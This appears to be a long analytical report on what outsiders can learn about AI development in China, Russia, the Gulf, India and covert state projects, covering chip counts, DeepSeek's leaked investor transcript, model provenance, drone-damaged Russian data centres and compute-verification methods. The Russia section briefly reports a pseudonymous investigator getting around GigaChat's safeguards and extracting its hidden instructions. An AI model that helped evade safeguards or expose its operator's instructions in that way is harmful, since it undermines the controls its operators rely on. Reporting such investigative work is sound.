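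American officials added little that outsiders could check. In April 2025 the House of Representatives' China committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips restricted from export to China. Its source was SemiAnalysis, so this was not an independent estimate. In June a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to get around export controls through shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek trained its published models on H800s and used H100s for other work.

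### V4 and the Huawei chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Training it therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. At V3's speed per chip, the run would have taken about 34 days on 10,000 H800s, or five and a half months on the 2,048 that trained V3. V4-Pro therefore gives only a minimum for the number of chips DeepSeek had, and almost any of the chip counts above would meet it.

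It is harder to establish which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei announced that its new Ascend 950 systems would support the model, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips in some of the training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei didn't specify which of them used its chips. In the V4 report, DeepSeek says it used both Nvidia and Ascend hardware to test one technique for moving data between chips while they calculate. The gains it reports are for running a finished model or generating practice answers during later training, so they do not show that Ascend chips were used for the main training run.

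The release dates also make it less likely that DeepSeek used the Ascend 950 for the main training run. Huawei planned to release the first version of the chip in the first quarter of 2026 and the version meant for training in the fourth. DeepSeek released its model in April, so it had probably finished the main run before it could install many of the chips.

Huawei's older Ascend chips could in principle have trained V4-Pro. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that the training took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as V4-Pro, and finds Meituan's account technically plausible, though nobody outside the company has verified it. But in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascends and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while keeping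 Huawei's for inference.

Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs. If so, DeepSeek still prefers Western chips, as Epoch AI forecast.

### Where the transcript came from

On 20 May 2026 Liang spoke for nearly four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Fragments of the conversation circulated in Chinese AI and investment circles for about a month, according to iFeng's finance pages, and a document of about 30,000 characters began to spread on the evening of 22 July. iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) published extracts the next day.

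Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the document when Zhang reported on it in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Momentum Works, a consultancy that translated part of it, gives a similar warning. Beliūnas worked from a transcription of the audio, checked against the Chinese text, and found that speech recognition had garbled some model names.

The best evidence that the transcript is genuine is DeepSeek's reaction to the leak. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company suspended its second funding round, and Bloomberg wrote that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. That would be an odd reaction to a forgery. Beliūnas adds that Liang's pricing rule, a profit of about six times the cost of computing, matches the 545 per cent margin that DeepSeek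 had calculated for its own service in 2025. This evidence is weaker because a forger could have looked up the margin. The transcript is probably genuine in substance, but any single number in it could be a slip of the tongue or a transcription error.

### How far it agrees with the earlier estimates

DeepSeek's V4 report gave a capability lag of three to six months. A month later, Liang told investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind, although in iFeng's extract he also mentions 6 to 12 months and then two years within a few sentences. He was explaining why DeepSeek needed to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the gap. CAISI's tests are better evidence than either of DeepSeek's figures, and they put V4 Pro about eight months behind, between the report's estimate and Liang's main figure.

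On chips, the transcript conflicts with the best outside estimate. Liang said that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 H-series cards, and that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. It would therefore have had fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's rated 8-bit speed, so if the other 30,000 chips were H20s, the estimate by Patel and colleagues for January 2025 comes to:

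10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100-equivalents

That is at least two and a half times what Liang's account allows, and for a date more than a year earlier. Cancelled H20 orders can't explain the difference, because H20s make up only 4,500 of the total. Liang may have counted only DeepSeek's chips and left out High-Flyer's, or Patel and colleagues may have overestimated. Liang also had a reason to leave out any chips that DeepSeek wasn't supposed to have.

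Liang seems to have come close to admitting that DeepSeek had such chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he said that other Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He could have meant smuggled Nvidia chips, or chips that Beijing discourages companies from buying. His remark is consistent with the official's claim of June 2025, but he did not specify how many chips or what type.

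The Huawei figures suggest something similar. Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which would come to about 8,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratio of about half an H100 each. Even if all of them had been delivered by May and were included in the 20,000, they could not account for "most" of it. If Liang's numbers are right, at least 2,000 H100-equivalents of other chips must also have arrived that spring.

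Liang also estimated that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for answering users' requests, but puts the ratio for training at eight or ten to one. Liang said that matching the largest American models would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. At Cunningham's training ratio, it would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, far more than the 160,000 that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia.

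His claim to work with a twentieth of the Americans' computing power seems to understate the gap. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 alone has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly 60 times DeepSeek's 20,000.

### What DeepSeek wants

Liang's aims have been the easiest thing to learn, because he has described them fairly consistently since 2023, when he told 36Kr that he was pursuing AGI. In the transcript, he calls consumer and business products by-products of that work and promises to keep releasing even the strongest models openly. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, also reads the transcript as showing that Liang puts an ultimate goal in AI ahead of short-term gains. DeepSeek has so far acted in line with these statements, and it published V4's weights.

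The transcript adds detail that no interview had given. Liang said the next big problem was making models learn continually, and that DeepSeek wanted each model to help build its successor. He also said half of the core researchers were labelling data for the later stages of training. On 31 July DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash whose improvement came entirely from such later training, which fits his account.

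Liang is less reliable on DeepSeek's relations with the state. He told the investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", yet Zhang lists the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund among those investors. An investment isn't a subsidy, but DeepSeek's ties to Beijing are closer than the remark suggests. ChinaTalk also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours, perhaps because the investors didn't ask.

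### Scoring the methods

| Method | Capability | Cost | Chip stock | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers and testing models | Right, and early | Right for the final run | Gives only a minimum | Some clues |
| DeepSeek's own public statements | Somewhat flattering | Plausible for the final run | Incomplete | Right |
| Specialist analysts | Right, and early | Right that the total was far higher; amount unresolved | Unresolved | Right that it was no side project |
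| American officials and rival executives | Not tested here | Not tested here | One claim probably wrong, others unproven | Not tested here |
| Financial markets | Late | Wrong | Not tested here | Not tested here |
| The leaked transcript | Too vague to settle the lag | Little new | Unresolved | Right on research, doubtful on the state |

The analysts' two unresolved entries amount to one, since the $1.6 billion estimate for servers depends on the number of chips. If DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents before 2026, the server estimate was much too high as well. An outsider would need purchase records or access to the data centres to settle the chip count, and a company that had bought chips in breach of American rules would be unlikely to offer either.

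## What can be seen of AI development in Russia, the Gulf and India?

Russia's two main developers of large language models are Yandex and the state-run Sberbank, usually called Sber. Sber makes GigaChat, and Yandex makes Alice AI, which it introduced in October 2025 as the model behind its digital assistant. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) lists smaller efforts by T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries.

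In September 2026, Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said Russia was half a year behind China. According to Kommersant, he added that Chinese models trail American ones by the same amount and that Russia was China's equal except in computing power. CAISI has measured China's lag in months, but nobody outside Russia seems to have done the same for Russia, so Gref's claim has to be tested indirectly.

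### What scores and customers show

In late 2025, the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models' answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. It ranked behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Russian developers should have an advantage in their own language, so the low rank suggests a lag of more than half a year. However, the rank doesn't directly measure the lag in time, and many versions of a few foreign models could fill the places above it.

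Russian models do much better on SLAVA, a test of 14,000 questions about Russia. They held the top six places in early 2026. Researchers at ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, warn that SLAVA mainly tests local knowledge and doesn't show how well a model can program or do mathematics. Specialists from Sber and Yandex took part in the study, according to Inc. Russia, so hostility to Russian models doesn't explain the warning.

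Sber's self-reported scores have also raised doubts. Clark (2025) noted in *Import AI 417* that an open-weight GigaChat model solved 38 per cent of the problems on a common coding test, while Sber claimed 87 per cent for its closed GigaChat 2 Max. Clark called the jump improbably big. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Sber to some extent, but outsiders had no way to check the closed model. Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's deputy, has been more modest than Gref. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, he told Reuters that the models Sber offers to build for friendly governments would at first be less intelligent in some areas than those of Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek.

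Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models processed only 54 per cent of the tokens on its platform for businesses in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2 per cent and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, together more than a third. Price partly explains these shares, so they don't prove that the Chinese models are better.

### Russian models with Chinese weights

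Yandex states in its documentation that it started one training pipeline from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and Alice AI from those of the larger Qwen3-235B. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. Yandex says that starting from Qwen's weights instead cut Alice AI's training time by an order of magnitude, according to bne IntelliNews. The same article cites tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, which found that the T-Bank and MTS models also build on Qwen.

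This may explain the half-year lag. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and Yandex introduced Alice AI six months later. A company that adapts each new Chinese model can stay about half a year behind as long as Chinese companies keep releasing good ones. The lag then mostly reflects how quickly Yandex can adapt a model, and it would grow if Alibaba kept its best weights private, as it has with the larger Qwen 4.

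Gref, however, speaks for GigaChat, whose origins are disputed. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat was the only major Russian model not built on Qwen, but reported that its developers admitted DeepSeek's V3 had "inspired" it. The Moscow Times' *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025) described DeepSeek's code as the basis of an earlier version, GigaChat MAX.

In the most serious accusation, Duo:Uno (2025), in *A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications*, alleged that Sber had taken public money for a Russian model and delivered a lightly modified DeepSeek. This is also the weakest source, because the author is pseudonymous and the moderators of LessWrong, an internet forum, rejected the post for not meeting their standard for new users. Duo:Uno compared the configurations and designs of GigaChat and DeepSeek, tried to get around GigaChat's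 safeguards, and extracted its hidden instructions.

GigaChat 3 and DeepSeek V3 have similar designs. GigaChat 3's largest version has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, 37 billion of them active. But DeepSeek published its design for anyone to use, and a developer can copy it without copying the weights.

Outsiders could settle this by comparing the two models' weights, both of which are public. A model that starts as a copy of another usually keeps strong traces of the original weights, and these number-by-number similarities don't appear between models that start from different random weights. The comparison might miss the traces if Sber had deliberately disguised them.

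### What the new categories disclose

Russia's AI law of 26 July 2026 creates two official categories of model. A "sovereign" model must be developed at every stage by a Russian company without foreign solutions, and the company must be able to reproduce it fully with its own technology. A "national" model must also have a Russian developer but may contain foreign components with open licences. Both kinds of developer must process and store users' data in Russia. Developers with either status will get easier access to training data from March 2027, according to Inc. Russia.

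A company that applies for a status therefore makes a statement about its model's origins. Alice AI, as Yandex describes it, could qualify only as national. If Sber applies for sovereign status for GigaChat, it will be formally denying that the model contains DeepSeek's weights. Outsiders could then compare this claim with the published files.

Russia will require AI developers to give a testing laboratory the model itself, documents on its architecture and details of its filters, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia va începe testarea modelelor AI pentru respectarea „valorilor tradiționale”*, which relies on unnamed sources of the newspaper Vedomosti. The laboratory will check whether the model's answers respect "traditional values". Models that pass can be used in government contracts and get access to government data. The public will probably see little beyond the label showing that a model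 passed. The Federal Security Service (FSB) is among the agencies reviewing the detailed rules, so the security services should end up knowing far more about Russian models than anyone abroad.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects developers to go beyond what the rules require as a precaution. It cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused to answer sensitive questions. A small test of GigaChat 3's downloaded weights, described in *Iva's Shortform*, found less censorship. Iva put 21 politically sensitive questions to the model in Russian and got three refusals and three answers biased towards Russia. Qwen, asked about China in Chinese, gave 19 biased answers. Besides the small number of questions, the test is limited by its use of an AI model to write and judge them. Both findings about the Russian models could still be right if Sber and Yandex apply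 most of their censorship in their online services, since it would then be absent from the downloaded weights.

Criticism from inside Russia is also useful evidence. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s “Sovereign AI” Plan* reports that in April the state oil company Rosneft questioned whether sovereign and national models were feasible at all. Natalya Kasperskaya, a prominent software executive, complained that the law would entrench Sber and Yandex. Both had commercial reasons to object, but they are better placed than most foreigners to know what Russian developers can do.

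### Chips and power

Nvidia has not officially sold chips to Russia since 2022. The Wall Street Journal analysed United Nations trade data and found that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84 per cent below their pre-war level. The share from China and Hong Kong rose from 22 per cent in 2021 to 92 per cent.

China's share of Russia's imports grew because other sellers left, but its own deliveries seem to have fallen too. If Russia's total imports in 2021 are set at 100 units, 22 came from China and Hong Kong. On the same scale, Russia imported 16 units in 2024, about 15 of them from China and Hong Kong.

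Customs data miss chips that smugglers declare as something else. Moscow State University's newest supercomputer, MSU-270, contains Nvidia equipment that came through a Chinese intermediary, according to The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter*. The tender papers listed the parts under a nonexistent brand, "SOLAR PEAK", but the specifications matched Nvidia's products. The journalists noticed this in public purchasing records, the same kind that analysts use to study China.

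Smuggling seems to have become harder. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that grey imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat during Vladimir Putin's visit to China in May, but Chinese chipmakers supply domestic customers first. The state-owned bank VTB began moving its AI work to Chinese chips in March, but a bank that mainly runs finished models needs far fewer chips than a developer training a new one.

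Russia is also short of electricity. Gref estimates that the country lacks up to 300 MW of new data-centre capacity each year, and the Moscow region will add only 66 MW in 2026 instead of the planned 199 MW, according to the Italian site Notizie.it. Gref wants state support for data centres, so his estimate may be too high. Still, all this evidence contradicts the idea that Russia is six months from matching China by its own efforts.

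### What the drone strikes revealed

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres in eleven days. The dates come from an Associated Press story published in Fortune, *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

| Date | Place | Owner | Known computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov supercomputers |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | No publicly known supercomputer |
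| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Galushkin supercomputer |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sber | Supercomputer planned for 2027 |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte | Servers for the social network |

The owners disclosed little about the damage, but a cloud company has to warn its customers when something fails. Yandex announced power problems in one zone of its cloud from about 1.31 a.m. on the night of the first strike. Open-source groups identified the burning site as Sasovo, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Outsiders could combine the two reports to work out which building served that zone.

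Some basic facts about Yandex's data centres are still unclear. The Associated Press reports that the company has six, while Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports five major ones. Yandex has described Sasovo as its largest, but Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) says the largest is Kaluga.

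The reports of lost capacity are also hard to reconcile. Kommersant puts Yandex's loss at about 115 MW, which is 6 per cent of Russia's estimated 1.8 GW. The Moscow Times reports that the sites hit in October held roughly 11 per cent of national capacity. Adding the 82 MW planned for Sber's unfinished Balakovo site would give almost exactly 11 per cent, but The Moscow Times links its figure to an article published two days before the Balakovo strike. Part of Yandex's capacity may have survived, or the two newspapers may have used different national totals. Notizie.it reported the same 11 per cent as destroyed rather than hit, which no owner has confirmed.

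A data centre's power capacity is a poor guide to AI computing in Russia. The Balakovo data centre was to hold up to 120,000 servers, according to the Ukrainian business site Ekonomichna Pravda, which leaves less than 700 watts for each. A server with eight modern AI chips can draw around 10,000 watts, so most of the building must have been meant for ordinary computing, such as running a bank's systems.

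Russia's supercomputers are better evidence of its ability to train models. Chervonenkis, the most powerful that Russia has disclosed, ranked 19th in the world in 2021. Its measured speed of 21.53 × 10^15 high-precision operations per second would now rank it 101st. Yandex built it with Nvidia A100s, each rated at up to 19.5 × 10^12 such operations per second, so it must have at least 1,100 of them. If the chips reached about two thirds of their rated speed in the ranking test, there are about 1,650. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so Chervonenkis has about 500 H100-equivalents. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 160 times as many.

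The same numbers show how long Chervonenkis would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek V3. An A100 is rated at 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek's chips achieved about a third of their 16-bit rating:

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (1,650 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.33) ≈ 1.9 × 10^7 seconds, or about seven months

If starting from Chinese weights cuts the time to a tenth, from seven months to three weeks, Yandex has a good reason to use Qwen.

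The estimate is also relevant to GigaChat. According to a summary of a Kommersant report on the tech site iXBT, a source told the newspaper that Yandex's three supercomputers hold 73 per cent of Russia's total supercomputer capacity and Sber's machines 23 per cent. Chervonenkis is the largest of Yandex's three, so it must hold at least 24 per cent, slightly more than all of Sber's machines combined. If Sber trained GigaChat 3 from scratch on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, it would therefore have needed at least seven months on all its known supercomputers. Sber may have done that, used far fewer tokens, had chips that appear in no ranking, or started from someone else's weights. Published capacity figures can't show which, but they give more reason to check the weights.

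Nobody outside Yandex knows whether its supercomputers survived the fire. Four specialists told T-invariant, a Russian science outlet in exile, that serious damage was very likely. Yandex had written on its blog that it cools its servers with filtered outside air. In a fire, that air carries soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards. The specialists' reasoning, which Meduza republished, is sound, but it is based on the building's design, not an inspection. Kommersant reports that replacing the machines under sanctions could take up to two years.

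Russia may build some data centres where drones are less likely to reach them. UNIAN, citing the New York Times, reports that Putin has approved a programme to build them in Kuzbass and Yakutia, far from the front, possibly using disused coal mines for protection.

### What stays dark in Russia

These rankings include only machines whose owners chose to disclose them. Even colleagues may know little about the others, as the case of MSU-270 shows. Katerina Tikhonova, who is widely reported to be Putin's daughter, controls it, and only a small circle may use it. One researcher told T-invariant that he had spent two years asking staff at the university's own computing centre what went on at MSU-270, but they couldn't tell him because they weren't allowed in. In April, the AI institute that Tikhonova heads won an award for a joint project with China that nobody has described in public.

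Military AI is easier to observe once it is used on the battlefield. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) describes Russian forces using AI to guide attack drones by sight when jamming cuts their radio link, and to improve swarm tactics and logistics. Ukrainians can examine a drone's wreckage, but the model inside has to fit on a small chip, so it is almost no help in judging whether the army is training large models. Outsiders have even less evidence about the security services, which could be running a modified GigaChat or Qwen on their own machines without any sign of it in published models, customs records or cloud outages.

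Emigrants provide some of the missing information. Russian officials have admitted that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not return. Some, including the former technology executive Yury Podorozhnyy, still talk to former colleagues. Podorozhnyy told the Wall Street Journal that Russia did not have enough AI chips even for its current needs. Emigrants can also speak without much fear of prosecution. But they know the civilian companies they used to work for much better than any secret programme, and their knowledge is going out of date.

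### The Gulf states and India

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India buy their best chips openly, mostly from American companies. The sellers therefore keep records of these purchases outside the buyers' countries, and the American government also keeps records of sales to the Gulf states.

| Country | Main builders | Where the chips come from | Who outside has records |
|---|---|---|---|
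| United Arab Emirates | G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, the AI university MBZUAI | Nvidia and Cerebras, partly through American cloud companies | US licensing officials, chip makers, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, owned by the state investment fund | Mostly Nvidia | US licensing officials, chip makers |
| India | Sarvam AI and university groups | Nvidia, often through Indian cloud companies | Chip makers; the Indian government also announces allocations |

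Emirati developers have published unusual detail about their models. When the Technology Innovation Institute released the weights of Falcon 180B in 2023, it said it had trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. The usual formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek V3 took a year later. Amazon would know if the number of chips were wrong, and it has no stake in the institute's reputation. Some later Emirati models build on existing ones. K2 Think, which MBZUAI and G42 released in 2025, is based on Qwen2.5-32B, which Yandex also used.

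In 2025, US rules required a licence to export the best AI chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. NISS and CADEP's *NISS CADEP Digest October 2025* (2025) lists the US approval of some Nvidia sales to the Emirates that October. A month later, the United States authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, with security and reporting conditions. Microsoft also announced that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates and licences for 60,400 more. Together these come to roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents, if Microsoft's conversion is based on the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI has to estimate such figures for Chinese sites from satellite images.

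A licence limits how many chips a supplier may ship but doesn't show how many have been delivered. Nvidia's H200s for China, for example, remain unshipped. The required reports go to American officials, who don't publish them. Even a supplier that knows exactly where its chips are may not know what a customer trains on them.

A data centre's location can also be a misleading guide to whose AI it supports. President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier data centres in both Gulf countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats those sites as potential American strategic assets. If OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, the model is still American, and counting chips by country would make Emirati AI look stronger than it is. Brookings also points out that host governments may have legal powers to demand data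 from such sites, and that outsiders might never hear about those demands.

Amazon has disclosed more about its data centre losses than Yandex has in Russia. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from the fire suppression systems, and later admitted that it could not restore customers' data at two of the sites. Yandex also told its customers how much data it had lost, but it hasn't disclosed the condition of its supercomputers. Unlike Yandex, which answers mainly to Russians, Amazon has shareholders and customers in dozens of countries who can demand an explanation.

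India is more open about who gets computing power. Its government subsidises chips for selected developers, and in 2025 it chose Sarvam AI to build a large Indian model and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months. At a third of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice what was used to train DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sarvam's training run was probably much smaller, since developers spend a lot of time on experiments. Still, an outsider can use a single government announcement to work out the most Sarvam could have done with the subsidised chips. Private Indian companies don't have to disclose the chips they rent with their own money.

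### Iran and North Korea

Neither Iran nor North Korea has released a frontier AI model, as far as public evidence shows. Both are under heavy sanctions, and neither can legally buy advanced American chips.

Iran had a strong technology sector in the 2010s, with its own versions of Amazon and Uber. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, argues that the sector declined because members of the elite seized successful companies and the founders gave up. If so, a commercial Iranian rival to DeepSeek is unlikely, but this is weak evidence about what the armed forces might do with smuggled chips and a downloaded Chinese model.

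The best public evidence about Iran and North Korea concerns their use of models developed by others. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts used by hackers linked to the two countries for research, coding and deceptive emails. The companies could see this activity because the hackers were using an American service. If the hackers switched to running open-weight models on their own machines, they would leave no such record.

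## Could a state hide a large AI project?

A covert project is a large AI development effort whose sponsor conceals its existence or scale. A state that wants to hide a project's existence has to keep the building, the chips and the staff out of sight. It can hide the scale alone by using a known data centre, because the outside of the building doesn't show what the chips are doing.

How hard an AI project is to hide depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how sites of different sizes look from outside, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table adds how long each site would take to do the main training run for each of two known models, if its chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did when training V3.

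| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance | Time to train DeepSeek V4-Pro | Time to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre shipping container | 9 years | 480 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A building with the chillers of a hotel or hospital | 11 months | 48 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A small building with large cooling towers | 34 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A campus of very large halls | 3 days | 6 months |

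A secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore train a model similar to the best Chinese open model of April 2026 in about a month. A state would need a site several times larger to repeat the training of a 2025 American flagship model within a year.

### Why outsiders would probably notice

Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed 300 MW of power, enough to supply 250,000 households, according to Pilz and colleagues. If the trends they measured continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will need 9 GW. A state that wanted to lead the world in AI secretly would have to hide a site that used more power each year.

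A covert project would also need chips, which depend on a few suppliers. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is impossible for now. A covert project would therefore have to divert chips from known production or get them from smugglers. In China, diverting 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 11 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and companies already short of chips might well notice.

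Hundreds of specialists would know something about the work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether AI companies could hide a sudden leap in their systems, lists the objection that leaks become more likely as more people know. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the project each year. With 50 people, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent a year. With 500, it is about 39 per cent in one year and 78 per cent over three.

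That calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a credible threat of prison could keep all of them quiet at once. Evidence from real cases is mixed. Liang Wenfeng's private talk to DeepSeek's investors was circulating online two months later, but staff at Moscow State University's computing centre could not tell a colleague what its newest supercomputer was for.

Governments also use their own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection, known as national technical means, to monitor other countries without their cooperation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to search for violations of any future AI agreement and report them to an international body, much as they do for nuclear weapons technology.

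### Why they might miss it

Satellite detection seems to fail for data centres below about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better.

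Large cooling towers also look more unusual beside a small building than beside a big one. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of bigger ones. A data centre inside a large factory or on a military base would therefore stand out much less.

Electricity records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 MW is large enough for a power company to notice, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A foreign government would need the power company's help, or a spy inside it, to see the records.

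Private researchers can't photograph everything. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that price, one set of images covering China would cost about $144 million, and it would be out of date by the time anyone had looked through it.

A state could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that improved methods of distributed training could let data centres with around 5,000 chips each act as one. Fast connections make training easier at a few large sites, so legal projects have good reason to use them, but a project that broke an agreement would have reason to accept the added difficulty to avoid detection.

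More efficient training may help a covert project most of all. If efficiency improves for two years at the rate SemiAnalysis estimated, a model as good as Grok 4 would take a sixteenth of the compute, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could train it in under four months instead of five years. This assumes that the hidden team learns the new methods, which is fairly easy while companies publish them. Pilz and colleagues also found that chips' computing power per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the same 10 MW would supply more than four times as much compute after five years.

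A large project is harder for China to hide if it uses Chinese chips, because they need about twice as much power as Nvidia's for the same computing. At Huawei's Horinger site, each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kilowatts, so a site with those chips would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the state actively conceals it, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. That seems about right. A capable state could probably hide a project that repeats what the leading developers did a year or two earlier, but it would have far more trouble hiding one that overtakes them.

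### Which checks work without permission?

Two long studies list ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart's study covers how to locate AI chips, check that known chips are not being used for a forbidden training run, and check that a safety test was run on the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer is meant to work largely independently of the others, so that the whole system does not fail if one layer does. This working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, is based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

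The table sorts the main proposals by what the monitored state would have to provide. The six layers are in bold, and the last column gives the two studies' assessments of their readiness.

| Check | What the monitored state must provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Nothing | In use; Baker and colleagues call them a supplement |
| **National intelligence** | Nothing | In use; effectiveness unclear |
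| **Whistleblower programmes** | Ideally, legal protection | Could start soon |
| **Interviews with staff** | Access to people | Could start soon |
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Entry to data centres | Could start at once |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Entry and changes to equipment | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| **Power meters and other sensors**, with repeats of declared work | Entry, declarations, and code and data | Unsolved technical problems |
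| **Devices that read traffic between chips** | Entry, declarations and new hardware | Needs development |
| **Security features inside chips** | New or modified chips | Simple versions on sale; not secure against a state |

Only the methods in the first two rows work entirely without the host's consent. An engineer can contact a foreign government on her own initiative, but many people would dare to use a whistleblowing programme only if they were protected at home.

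The sensors and repeated calculations are parts of one procedure, known as compute accounting. A data centre's operator first declares what its chips did. Inspectors then choose parts of that work, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Power meters provide an independent estimate of how hard the chips were working. Finally, the inspectors add up the chip-hours they can't account for and assess whether these would be enough for a forbidden training run.

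For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could confirm 6.9 million of them, 300,000 would remain unexplained. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million for V3, so the operator would need more than nine months of unexplained chip-hours to train a similar model. An agreement could use such estimates to limit the unexplained chip-hours, and lower the limit as training became more efficient. The weak point is that the two sides would still have to build the trusted computers. The operator must be sure that these computers won't leak its model, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged them.

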